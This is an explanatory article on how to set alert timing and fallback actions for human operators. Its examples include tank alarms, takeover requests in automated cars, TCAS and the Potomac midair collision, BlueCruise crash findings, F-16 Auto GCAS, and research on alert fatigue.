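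It is often better to base the alarm on the time left until the tank is full than on its level. The system divides the space left in the tank by the rate of rise and sounds the alarm when the result falls to 12 minutes. That happens at 76 percent in the slower case and 52 percent in the faster one, and a tank standing steadily at 80 percent causes no alarm. However, rates are harder to measure than levels. A ripple that lifts the surface by half a point in five seconds looks like a rise of 6 points a minute. To ignore such ripples, the system has to average over a longer period, which leaves the operator less time.

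Sometimes the calculated alarm setting is unusable because the alarm would sound during normal operation. The designer then has to change something else, for example by fitting a faster valve, keeping less in the tank or making the fault easier to diagnose. If none of these is possible, the shut-off has to be automatic.

### Why the average driver is the wrong one to plan for

Across the 129 driving studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, the average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds. If takeover times follow a log-normal curve with that mean and a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, which is similar to the spread in many experiments, a designer who allowed exactly 2.7 seconds would give 41 percent of drivers too little time.

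The table shows how much time drivers need if the slower ones are to be included, and how far ahead a car travelling at 130 km/h would have to make its request. The last column adds 93 metres for stopping, at the deceleration of 7 metres per second squared used in the earlier examples.

| Share of drivers who respond in time | Response time (seconds) | Distance travelled before responding (metres) | Distance including stopping (metres) |
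|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 88 | 181 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 158 | 251 |
| 99% | 7.0 | 254 | 347 |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 360 | 453 |

The car has to detect the problem about two and a half times as far away to protect 99.9 percent of drivers as to protect half of them.

The bottom row is also the least certain, because it depends heavily on the assumed curve. If the times followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, 99.9 percent of drivers would respond within 6.7 seconds. Without assuming a curve, researchers would need about 3,000 drivers to face the same takeover, and all of them to respond in time, to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a thousand would be late. That is about two-thirds as many people as took part in all 129 studies.

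The designer has to plan for more of the slow drivers when the cars make more requests or when a late response has worse consequences. If a fleet makes 100,000 urgent requests a year, a time budget that is long enough for 99 percent of drivers results in 1,000 late responses, and one that is long enough for 99.9 percent results in 100. Neither number is tolerable if every late driver hits a barrier at full speed. The car therefore also needs a fallback action, which international rules on automated lane keeping normally allow only after ten seconds have passed since the request.

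### What extra time can and can't do

Nuclear engineers have long used a curve of this kind for control rooms. It is part of THERP (the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the American nuclear regulator. The curve gives the probability that a crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event after a given number of minutes, which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Serious accidents are too rare to provide many measurements, so the curve is based largely on expert judgement.

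Such a curve is likely to flatten because some people won't respond however long they have. Suppose that one driver in a hundred stays asleep, while the others follow the log-normal curve above. About 2 percent of all drivers then fail to respond within seven seconds and 1.1 percent within ten, and no amount of extra time can bring the figure below 1 percent. A louder alert might still help the sleeping driver. In a control room, a crew that has settled on the wrong explanation may also gain little from extra minutes, unless something makes them doubt it.

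When process engineers calculate how well a plant is protected, they assume that operators will sometimes fail to respond to an alarm. Suppose that the valve on a tank sticks once in ten years, and that the operator fails to stop the overflow one time in ten. The engineers can then expect an overflow once in a hundred years, which may be good enough if the tank holds water. If it holds petrol and the limit is one overflow in 10,000 years, overflows have to be a hundred times rarer. A second alarm is unlikely to achieve that, because an operator who is away from the desk will miss both alarms, whereas an automatic shut-off doesn't depend on the operator.

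An alarm deserves even less credit if it can fail together with the equipment it monitors. A level sensor that sticks at 70 percent can make the controller keep filling the tank. If the alarm uses the same sensor, it will not sound, however much time its designer allowed for the operator to respond.

### The assumptions behind the Boeing 737 MAX

These calculations also depend on measurements of the response under realistic conditions. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty angle-of-attack reading made an automatic system called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it promptly, as they would with similar faults in the controls.

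The NTSB reviewed this assumption in 2019. Boeing had tested it in a simulator by making the nose go down, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause this. A real sensor failure also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews had to deal with all of these at once, and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

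Boeing's test could show how pilots respond to one unexpected movement in an otherwise quiet cockpit, which is much easier than responding amid other alerts. Designers could make the same mistake with the tank. The stuck valve may also upset a pump and a heater, each with its own alarms, so a drill with only the level alarm would give too short a response time. Designers need to start the test with the fault itself and let it trigger the alerts it would trigger in service, without the operators knowing what is coming.

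### How TCAS divides the work between two alerts

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which repeats the backward calculation continuously during flight. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out each aircraft's distance, direction and altitude from the replies.

Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the approximate time to the closest approach. Two aircraft one nautical mile apart have 18 seconds left if they are closing at 200 knots, but only six at 600 knots. An alert at a fixed distance would therefore come too late for fast encounters or needlessly early for slow ones.

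TCAS uses a distance limit as well as a time limit, because time alone may not give enough warning when aircraft converge slowly. Two aircraft closing at 20 knots are only about 200 metres apart when 20 seconds remain, and a small turn by either pilot could bring them together much sooner. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the first alert for an aircraft descending below 900 feet comes about 20 seconds before the closest approach or at 0.3 nautical miles, whichever is sooner.

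TCAS II, the version that large airliners carry, has two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory announces "Traffic, traffic" and highlights the other aircraft on a display so that the pilots can look for it. Although it is called an advisory, this alert needs the pilots' immediate attention. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory gives an instruction, such as "Climb, climb". When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate their instructions so that the aircraft don't both climb or both descend.

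Under American guidance, pilots should follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control, but should not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. This is a sensible use of limited time, provided that the resolution advisory arrives. The traffic advisory comes while pilots still have time to look around, and the resolution advisory can come later because the system has already chosen the manoeuvre.

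### Twenty seconds over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB reconstructed the last half-minute from the flight recorders and radar data.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 | An alert in the control tower reports a possible conflict |
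| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they can see the jet; TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" in the jet |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but another transmission blocks the important words |
| 15 | The helicopter's instructor pilot reports an aircraft in sight and asks to keep clear of it visually |
| 1 | The jet's nose-up controls move sharply |

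The tower's alert came first, but the controller could only respond by talking to someone else. He began his question six seconds later and his instruction three seconds after that. One of the helicopter pilots then pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which drowned out the words "pass behind". When one person has to relay an alert to another, the backward calculation has to include both people's response times and the possibility that the message won't get through.

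The jet's pilots received their alert directly, as a TCAS traffic advisory that sounded at 448 feet. They received no instruction, because TCAS blocks resolution advisories below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending. If the jet had been about 50 feet lower, TCAS would have shown the word "TRAFFIC" without any sound, as it does below 400 feet on a descent.

Twenty seconds is more than three times as long as the driver with the book has, but the pilots had a harder task. The alert did not announce where the helicopter was, so they would have had to check the display and then search for a few lights against a city at night. Bramble (2026) explains in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the captain was also turning onto the final approach, which meant controlling the thrust, speed and path by hand. The first officer was checking that the approach stayed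 stable, and probably also watching another aeroplane take off from an intersecting runway.

Neither pilot comments on the alert in the cockpit recording. The alert would not have allowed them to turn or climb unless they also saw the helicopter and judged it a danger. The NTSB concluded that the pilots would probably have followed an instruction if they had received one, and that this might have prevented the collision.

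Bramble also reports that investigators asked five PSA pilots about the altitude limits, and only one could state the limit that applied here. TCAS displays "TA ONLY" when it can't give instructions, but a busy pilot may not read it. A pilot who didn't know the limit could take the lack of an instruction to mean that the other aircraft was not a serious threat. Nobody knows whether this crew did so, but the lack of an instruction was ambiguous, as was the silence of the stall warning on Air France 447.

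The limits exist to prevent nuisance alerts. When engineers developed TCAS, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger resolution advisories in landing aircraft. Newer transponders can report that an aircraft is on the ground, which makes such alerts easier to avoid, but according to the NTSB, nobody adjusted the limits to use this capability.

Investigators simulated the accident with ACAS Xa, a newer system that no airline yet uses. It would have issued the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier, but its standard settings would also have blocked the instruction. When they lowered the limit to 300 feet, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90 percent. They also tried an existing style of alert that includes the other aircraft's position. It would have announced "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision and sounded again 35 seconds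 before it.

These results strongly support changing the system, but they come from simulations of a flight that ended in a collision, so they can't show how often the same settings would interrupt a safe landing. There would have been many opportunities for this near this airport, where aeroplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA evaluate whether it can safely lower the limits before requiring the change.

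The NTSB listed the limitations of the collision alerts as a contributing factor in the accident, but gave more weight to a helicopter route that ran close to the runway's approach path and to the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

### Can an alert come too early?

A driver who gets a correct takeover request early may look up, see an open road and decide that the car has made a mistake. Liang and colleagues cite a warning by Huang and Pitts that drivers who think this may not respond at all. Stating the reason and the distance in the request should help, because the driver would then know that the closed lane is still out of sight.

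Drivers may also put off taking over. *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving* (Tanshi and Söffker, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which drivers travelling at 70 to 80 km/h had eight seconds to deal with a stationary car or a motorway exit. They delayed their responses, apparently because the situations were too simple to need eight seconds.

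Liang and colleagues propose that the quality of a takeover follows an upside-down U as the time budget grows. Very short budgets lead to crashes and harsh manoeuvres. Longer budgets improve the outcome up to a point, after which the takeover becomes inefficient and less pleasant for the driver.

This curve is a hypothesis drawn from 100 articles, and nobody has measured it as a whole. Its "outcome" combines safety with comfort and efficiency. Liang and colleagues expect safety to remain high beyond the peak, so the curve gives little reason to shorten an urgent request. Drivers also disagree on where the peak is. Wan and Wu tested time budgets of up to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover, whereas the older drivers in a study by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15.

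Researchers' recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments, and in eight of them the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried, or a longer one. If the longest budget tried was seven seconds, an experiment can show that four seconds is worse than seven, but not that seven is enough, or at what point extra time begins to do harm.

The experiment in which Gomaa and colleagues varied the time budget included no hazards. The car travelled at up to 70 km/h and stopped driving itself when a visible countdown ended. Some drivers waited until the time had run out, which was reasonable because waiting did no harm. The other experiment included hazards, but always gave drivers seven seconds. The researchers advise giving less time when there is a hazard, but neither experiment compared different time budgets in hazardous situations.

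### Fitting the time budget to the driver

Since no fixed time budget suits every driver and situation, Liang and colleagues recommend adaptive ones. The car would predict how long its driver will need to take over and add extra time, called a takeover buffer. In the experiments they list, the recommended time budget averaged 6.0 seconds longer than the typical takeover time of 2.65 seconds. That average has the same weakness as the recommendations it is based on. In an experiment that varied the buffer from three to six seconds, four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below the researchers' limit.

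The manoeuvre itself takes up most of this buffer, because driving studies usually count the time budget up to the obstacle. At 120 km/h, a car needs about 79 metres to stop, which it would otherwise cover in 2.4 seconds. A four-second buffer therefore leaves a driver who intends to stop a margin of about 1.6 seconds.

Tanshi and Söffker count the time needed for the manoeuvre as well as the time needed to take over. For drivers travelling at 130 km/h towards a stationary car, they allowed four seconds for taking over and two for the manoeuvre the first time drivers met the situation. They had rounded the four seconds from an average, so many drivers would probably take longer. Even a driver who took exactly four seconds would then have been only 72 metres from the car, too close to stop by braking at 7 metres per second squared. That driver would have had to brake harder or steer around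 the car, with another vehicle approaching from behind in the next lane. Tanshi and Söffker avoided rounding up because they were concerned that too much time would delay responses, but for an obstacle at this speed too little time is surely the greater danger.

They also found that drivers took longer to respond when the request came with a picture of the situation, and concluded that the time budget should include time to look at the picture.

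An adaptive system needs to predict a slow response as well as a typical one. According to Liang and colleagues, the best-established predictors are the driving situation and sensors that show whether the driver's hands and feet are ready. Cameras that track the driver's gaze are promising but can fail in poor light, and measurements such as heart rate are even less dependable. If the car predicts that the driver will respond in three seconds but is often wrong by two, it should allow at least five seconds, plus time for the manoeuvre.

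If the car predicts that the driver will need more time to respond, it can provide that time by slowing down in advance. The prediction alone doesn't help a driver who needs ten seconds if the sensors recognise a blocked lane only five seconds away. Suppose the sensors reliably recognise a blocked lane at 250 metres. If the driver is reading and may need ten seconds to respond, the car can travel at no more than about 78 km/h and still leave room to stop. If the driver is watching the road and needs at most five seconds, the car can travel at up to about 121 km/h.

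## What the system does when nobody responds in time

Some operators will not answer an alert, however early it comes, so the designer has to decide what the system does when the time runs out. Driving software that switches off at that point leaves a car moving at 30 metres a second with nobody steering.

### From a louder alert to a closed valve

The mildest response is to repeat the alert or strengthen it, for example by adding a vibrating seat to a sound. This may rouse a dozing driver, but not one who has had a stroke. The system can also call someone else. Software that pages on-call engineers often tries the next person if the first hasn't acknowledged the page within a few minutes. Stronger responses are to slow down to gain time, stop altogether, or do the operator's task automatically. For an AI agent waiting for permission, stopping may just mean not taking the next step.

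A designer can combine several of these. The tank alarm in the earlier example sounds 12 minutes before the overflow, and the second valve takes two minutes to close. If the operator hasn't acted after three minutes, the system could call the shift supervisor, who would have seven minutes left to send the command. If neither has sent it after ten minutes, the system closes the valve. It should do this even if someone has acknowledged the alarm, because an operator may silence an alarm and then get distracted.

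A car can give its driver much more time by slowing down. The driver with the book has just under six seconds to start braking for the closed lane. If the car slows by 1 metre per second squared as soon as it makes the request, the driver has nearly eight. If it slows by 2, which is still gentle, it stops by itself after 225 metres, 15 metres short of the closure. However, the car would then slow down on a fast road at every request, including needless ones, even though most drivers would take over within a few seconds.

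### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what a Level 3 car must do when its driver doesn't respond. Many countries apply it, though not the United States. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

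The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car has to make the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, it makes the request as soon as it detects the problem.

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, shuts off any film or game on its own screens, and keeps driving |
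| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthens the request and adds a warning that the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", switching on the hazard lights and braking to a standstill |
| After stopping | Keeps the hazard lights on and stays where it is until the driver moves it |

While the car waits for the driver to respond, it may slow down, but it is not normally allowed to stop unless something is in its way. During the minimum risk manoeuvre, it should brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, except very briefly to get the driver's attention or after a severe failure.

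The driver can end the sequence by holding the wheel and steering or braking. Taking hold of the wheel without steering or braking ends it only if the car also detects that the driver is paying attention, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors.

The car normally waits ten seconds for the driver to respond, but after a severe failure of the vehicle or the lane keeping system it may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. Ten seconds is fairly generous, since by the earlier log-normal estimate 99.9 percent of drivers would have responded by then. At 30 metres a second, a car covers 300 metres in that time and needs at least another 112 metres to stop, so a request to take over for a motorway exit has to come more than 400 metres before the exit.

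The closed lane is only 240 metres away, so the car would reach it before the ten seconds ran out. However, a separate rule requires the car to carry out an emergency manoeuvre once braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can no longer prevent a collision. At this speed, that happens 90 metres from the closure, five seconds after the request. If the car recognises the cones as an obstacle, it should stop even if the driver is still reading. If its software doesn't recognise them, the car may neither make the request nor brake.

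The car also has to check beforehand that the driver could respond. Within the last 30 seconds, it must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it makes a takeover request. If a driver fell asleep just after showing both signs, the car could take 30 seconds to notice, give the warning for 15 seconds, and then wait at least 10 seconds for a response to the takeover request. It would travel nearly 1.8 kilometres before stopping. This delay is tolerable only because the car must be able to drive itself safely in the meantime.

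### The newer UN rules and the cars on sale

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety case, in which the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) identifies it as Regulation 185 and lists the fallback requirements among the parts that changed between April and June. A new UN regulation normally takes effect at least six months after the UN notifies the participating countries, so manufacturers probably can't use this one before 2027. According to the Council of the European Union, the same meeting's agenda included amendments to Regulation 157, so some of the 2023 values may change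 too.

Cars that let the driver look away are still rare. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under Regulation 157 in December 2021, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h in Germany. Ford plans to offer its first "eyes-off" system in 2028, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). Level 2 systems are far more common. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* reports that Ford equipped more than two million vehicles in 2025 with all or part of BlueCruise, its Level 2 system.

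### When the driver must keep watching

BlueCruise steers and controls the car's speed, and on certain mapped motorways drivers may take their hands off the wheel. As with any Level 2 system, they still have to watch the road. The car therefore has to respond to inattention without waiting to detect a hazard.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E responds when the driver stops watching the road. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze. If the driver looks away for five seconds straight, the car displays a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning that the driver can feel, and finally brakes to 10 km/h, or to a stop if it can't detect the lane markings. But a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds resets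 the five-second timer.

On 24 February 2024 in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at 75 miles an hour (120 km/h) and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB estimates that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. In the last five seconds, he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.0 to 1.6 seconds each time, and at the road for one second in total, but the monitoring software classified him as attentive.

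Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates the safety of new cars, has a stricter test. To earn its top rating, a car has to detect repeated glances away from the road that add up to ten seconds within any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. A Ford that met this standard would probably have alerted the driver again. He might have ignored that too, since he had gone back to the screen after the last alert. But a system that adds up glances could respond to another lapse within half a minute by slowing the car, which a system that restarts its count at every glance would rarely do.

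Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars at 72 miles an hour in a 45-mile-an-hour work zone, killing the drivers of both cars. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and had received an alert 26 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, the software classified her as looking at the windscreen, but she was probably looking at a phone held above the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators put another driver in the same position, the software consistently classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

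Neither Ford braked. Above 65 miles an hour, the cruise control ignores vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because Ford was concerned that it would mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars. Automatic emergency braking still works at that speed, but it needs strong evidence before it brakes, and Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems to have enough in conditions like these. The drivers therefore had to spot the kind of hazard that somebody glancing between a screen and the road is likely to miss.

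The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers' distraction and overreliance on the automation, and the second also to the driver's impairment. It recommended that Ford make the system count repeated glances and distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone in front of it. It also recommended that Ford prevent drivers from switching off emergency braking while BlueCruise is on. Ford replied that the investigation found no defects or equipment failures (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*), which is compatible with the NTSB's criticism of how Ford designed the system to work. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, had three open investigations of BlueCruise when the NTSB announced its findings, according to Shepardson.

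### What attention reminders achieve

Some evidence suggests that reminders change what drivers do, though not necessarily where they look. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, had 14 people drive a Tesla for a month, during which the cars issued nearly 4,000 attention reminders. After the first week, the number that escalated beyond the first stage fell by almost two-thirds. The drivers had learned to respond promptly, but they could respond by nudging the steering wheel, which didn't show that they were watching the road.

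Drivers can also miss the more important alert that the automation has switched off. While developing its own system, Ford tested General Motors' Super Cruise and found that 80 percent of participants missed critical warning cues when Super Cruise disengaged, according to Jacobs in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. Ford says it redesigned its displays and reworded its alerts before selling BlueCruise.

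Tesla's Autopilot originally judged drivers' attention only by the force of their hands on the wheel. The NTSB criticised this after several crashes, including one in Mountain View, California, in which the driver was playing a game on his phone. In December 2023, after NHTSA found the controls inadequate, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that strengthened the reminders to pay attention. NHTSA opened another inquiry in 2024 into whether the update was enough, because crashes had continued.

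A more recent Tesla crash shows that designers also have to decide which inputs count as a response. The NTSB found that the driver of a Model 3 had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the automation before the car hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The system was Full Self-Driving, not Autopilot, according to Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. The UN regulation, which applies only to automated lane keeping, is more cautious about such inputs. Under it, pressing the accelerator triggers a takeover request, and the car may weaken or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision.

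### A fighter that pulls up by itself

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) steers the aircraft away from the ground itself, because a fighter can't stop in mid-air and a pilot who has passed out can't respond to an alert, however loud. The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed it for pilots who have lost consciousness, lost their sense of which way is up, or become too absorbed in a task to notice the ground.

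The system combines the aircraft's position with a digital terrain map. Throughout the flight, it calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. The system does not intervene as long as that path clears the ground by a safe distance. Just before it would intervene, two arrowheads on the head-up display move towards each other, so an alert pilot can pull up first. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre and then hands back control.

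As a rough calculation, an aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second loses about 180 metres of height every second. Rolling upright takes one second, and so about 180 metres, and pulling up takes about another 470. The system can therefore wait until the aircraft is about 650 metres above the ground, plus a safety buffer. It waits that long because three seconds earlier the aircraft would be at nearly 1,200 metres, where a pilot might be diving at a target on purpose.

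The developers gave preventing collisions a lower priority than avoiding new dangers and staying out of the pilot's way. This order seems reasonable because pilots would probably switch off a safety system that kept interrupting them.

The Air Force began using Auto GCAS on F-16s in 2014 and has since credited it with saving at least ten pilots. In the best-known case, a student fainted during a hard turn over Arizona and his aircraft went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, and Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. Some of the other pilots might have recovered in time without the system, but the unconscious student almost certainly would not have.

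### Where fallback actions fall short

Auto GCAS works because a short, standard manoeuvre removes the danger and the aircraft has the data it needs to fly that manoeuvre. But the fault that makes a fallback action necessary may also make it fail, just as Air France 447 lost its autopilot along with its airspeed readings. To avoid this, designers have to give the fallback separate sensors or choose an action that doesn't depend on the missing data.

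Stopping a car can also be dangerous. The BlueCruise crashes killed the drivers of three cars that had stopped in a motorway lane, where a minimum risk manoeuvre may also leave a car. The UN regulation reduces this danger by allowing speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. But if traffic or a fault prevents a lane change, the car may still stop in its own lane.

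Operators may also respond more slowly if they know that the system will handle the situation without them, like the drivers who let the countdown run out in the experiment by Gomaa and colleagues. Suppose a fallback works 99 times in 100, but its presence raises the share of drivers who don't respond in time from 1 percent to 5 percent. The fallback is still well worth having, because it cuts the share of requests that end badly from 1 percent to 0.05 percent. But in emergencies that the fallback can't handle, 5 percent of requests would end badly instead of 1 percent.

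Under the UN regulation, drivers can't reactivate the system after a minimum risk manoeuvre until they restart the car, which gives them a small reason not to rely on the fallback.

### Letting drivers look away

If a system can't reach a safe state by itself, it should not permit inattention, because everyone's safety depends on the driver responding in time and some drivers won't. The UN regulation follows this principle by letting drivers read at the wheel only if the car can stop without them. Ford can point to the BlueCruise manual, which tells drivers to watch the road at all times, but a car still permits inattention in practice if it makes looking away easy and seldom warns drivers who do. The NTSB cites a survey in which owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers said that they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and believed it was safer to do them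 then than when driving by hand.

Manufacturers can reply that a full fallback is expensive and sometimes beyond current technology. To stop safely after a fault, a car may need a second power supply and backups for its brakes, steering and sensors. Requiring these in every Level 2 car would make the feature more expensive or lead manufacturers to withdraw it, and attentive drivers would lose whatever benefit it gives them. Ford told the Wall Street Journal that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers stay attentive, and pointed to more than half a billion miles of use. The mileage alone doesn't prove this, partly because the crash count may be incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum.

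The cost is a good reason not to require a Level 3 fallback in every car, but it doesn't justify a timer that a 0.2-second glance can reset. Counting glances, keeping emergency braking switched on and lowering the system's maximum speed are mostly software changes. BlueCruise's hands-on mode works at up to 113 miles an hour (182 km/h), which the NTSB considers far beyond what current emergency braking can handle. At a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, a car needs 163 metres to stop from 130 km/h and 35 metres from 60 km/h. A manufacturer whose sensors can't reliably detect a stationary car at motorway speed can limit the system to speeds at which they can, or do much more to ensure that the driver is watching.

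## Why repeated alerts stop working

If a car issues a takeover request every ten minutes and nine in ten are needless, then after a week a driver who is reading may well finish the page before looking up. This is called alert fatigue. Researchers use the term for at least three different processes, although the name suggests a tired operator.

A driver can stop responding to repeated alerts for three reasons. The first is habituation, in which the brain reacts less and less to a familiar signal, so the driver hardly notices the chime. The second is learned distrust, in which the driver hears the chime but expects another false alert. The third is overload, in which the driver notices the alert and believes it, but has no time for it because a phone call and two other warnings have arrived at the same time.

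| Mechanism | What should make it worse | What should make it better | Does it affect alerts that are always right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Many repetitions of the same signal | A break, or a signal that looks or sounds different | Yes |
| Learned distrust | A high share of false alerts | A run of accurate alerts, or a quick way to check them | No |
| Overload | Many alerts or other tasks at once | A quieter period | Yes |

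The reason an operator ignores alerts matters to a designer, because a new chime won't help a driver who has learned that the alerts are usually wrong. But the causes are hard to separate outside the laboratory, because a poor detector repeats its signal, gives the operator reasons to distrust it and creates extra work at the same time.

### Noticing the signal less

People habituate without deciding to. They stop noticing a ticking clock, for example, without concluding that it is unimportant, which makes habituation hard to study by asking people about it.

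Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2015) showed people computer security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and kept falling with further repetitions. In later work, the team scanned people over five days and found that the response only partly recovered overnight. They also ran a three-week field experiment in which people installing phone apps heeded permission warnings less as the weeks went by.

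The scans are good evidence that people process a familiar warning less, but weaker evidence that they ignore it. The brain responds less to almost any repeated picture, and someone who recognises a warning at a glance may need less effort to obey it. The field experiment measured behaviour, but its participants could also have learned to distrust the warnings because nothing bad happened when they ignored them.

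*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier study of on-screen alerts that prompted doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial. The doctors' response rate fell from about 50 percent to about 35 percent over 36 weeks. This looks like habituation, although the doctors may also have approached the most suitable patients first.

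Ancker and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. If habituation were the main problem, these clinicians should have accepted a new reminder most often in its first months. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six new reminders, the one for flu vaccination. Patients who came in late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere.

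This is some evidence against habituation, but six reminders are not many. The clinicians also typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year. A new one presumably looked much like the rest, so they may already have been used to reminders of that kind.

### Expecting a false alert

False alarms can make people distrust later warnings. Breznitz described this "cry-wolf" effect in a 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms. He had threatened volunteers with electric shocks, cancelled the threat, and found that the next warning frightened them less.

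Later experiments measured people's behaviour instead of their feelings. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were real. About 90 percent matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, responding to roughly three-quarters of the alarms when three-quarters were real. The rest responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

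When most alarms are real, matching the response rate to the share of real alarms leads to more mistakes than responding to every alarm. If 75 percent of alarms are real and the operator can't tell which, responding to all of them is right 75 percent of the time, while responding to a random 75 percent is right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

People do not always match their response rate to the share of alarms that are real. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant, much like the one Wiczorek and colleagues used to study graded alarms. In the first experiment, 56 students could not check the containers the alarm flagged. Depending on the group, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the alarms were real.

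In the 70 and 90 percent groups, 16 of the 21 students responded to almost every alarm. Of the 35 students in the other three groups, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some and not others, and three responded to nearly all. The average response rates in these three groups looked like matching, but partly because they combined students who ignored nearly every alarm with students who didn't.

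Manzey and colleagues had told the students how often the alarm was right and paid them for correct decisions, which may have encouraged more of them to choose one policy and stick to it. Students lost as many points for missing a fault as for making a needless repair, so ignoring alarms that were mostly false was the best strategy, and it left more time for their other task. Learned distrust can therefore be rational, but whether to act on it depends on the stakes. Under the threshold rule, an operator should respond even to an alarm with a 10 percent chance of being right if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a needless response.

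### When people can check

Most operators can check whether an alarm is right before they respond to it. A nurse can look at the patient, and a driver can look at the road. In their next experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 new participants check a container before deciding, which took about eight seconds away from their other work.

In one experiment where people could check whether alarms were real, the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore alarms after many false ones, almost disappeared. Of the 32 people whose alarms were real 10 or 30 percent of the time, two ignored more than half of them by the second half of the experiment. The rest checked most of the alarms, although most checks confirmed that nothing was wrong. People whose alarms were real 10 percent of the time made the right decision in 98 percent of cases. The figure was 82 percent for people whose alarms were real 70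 percent of the time, because they often obeyed alarms without checking.

This checking took time. Participants in the groups where at most half of the alarms were real completed about 61 units of their other task, compared with about 75 for students in the earlier experiment, who could not check.

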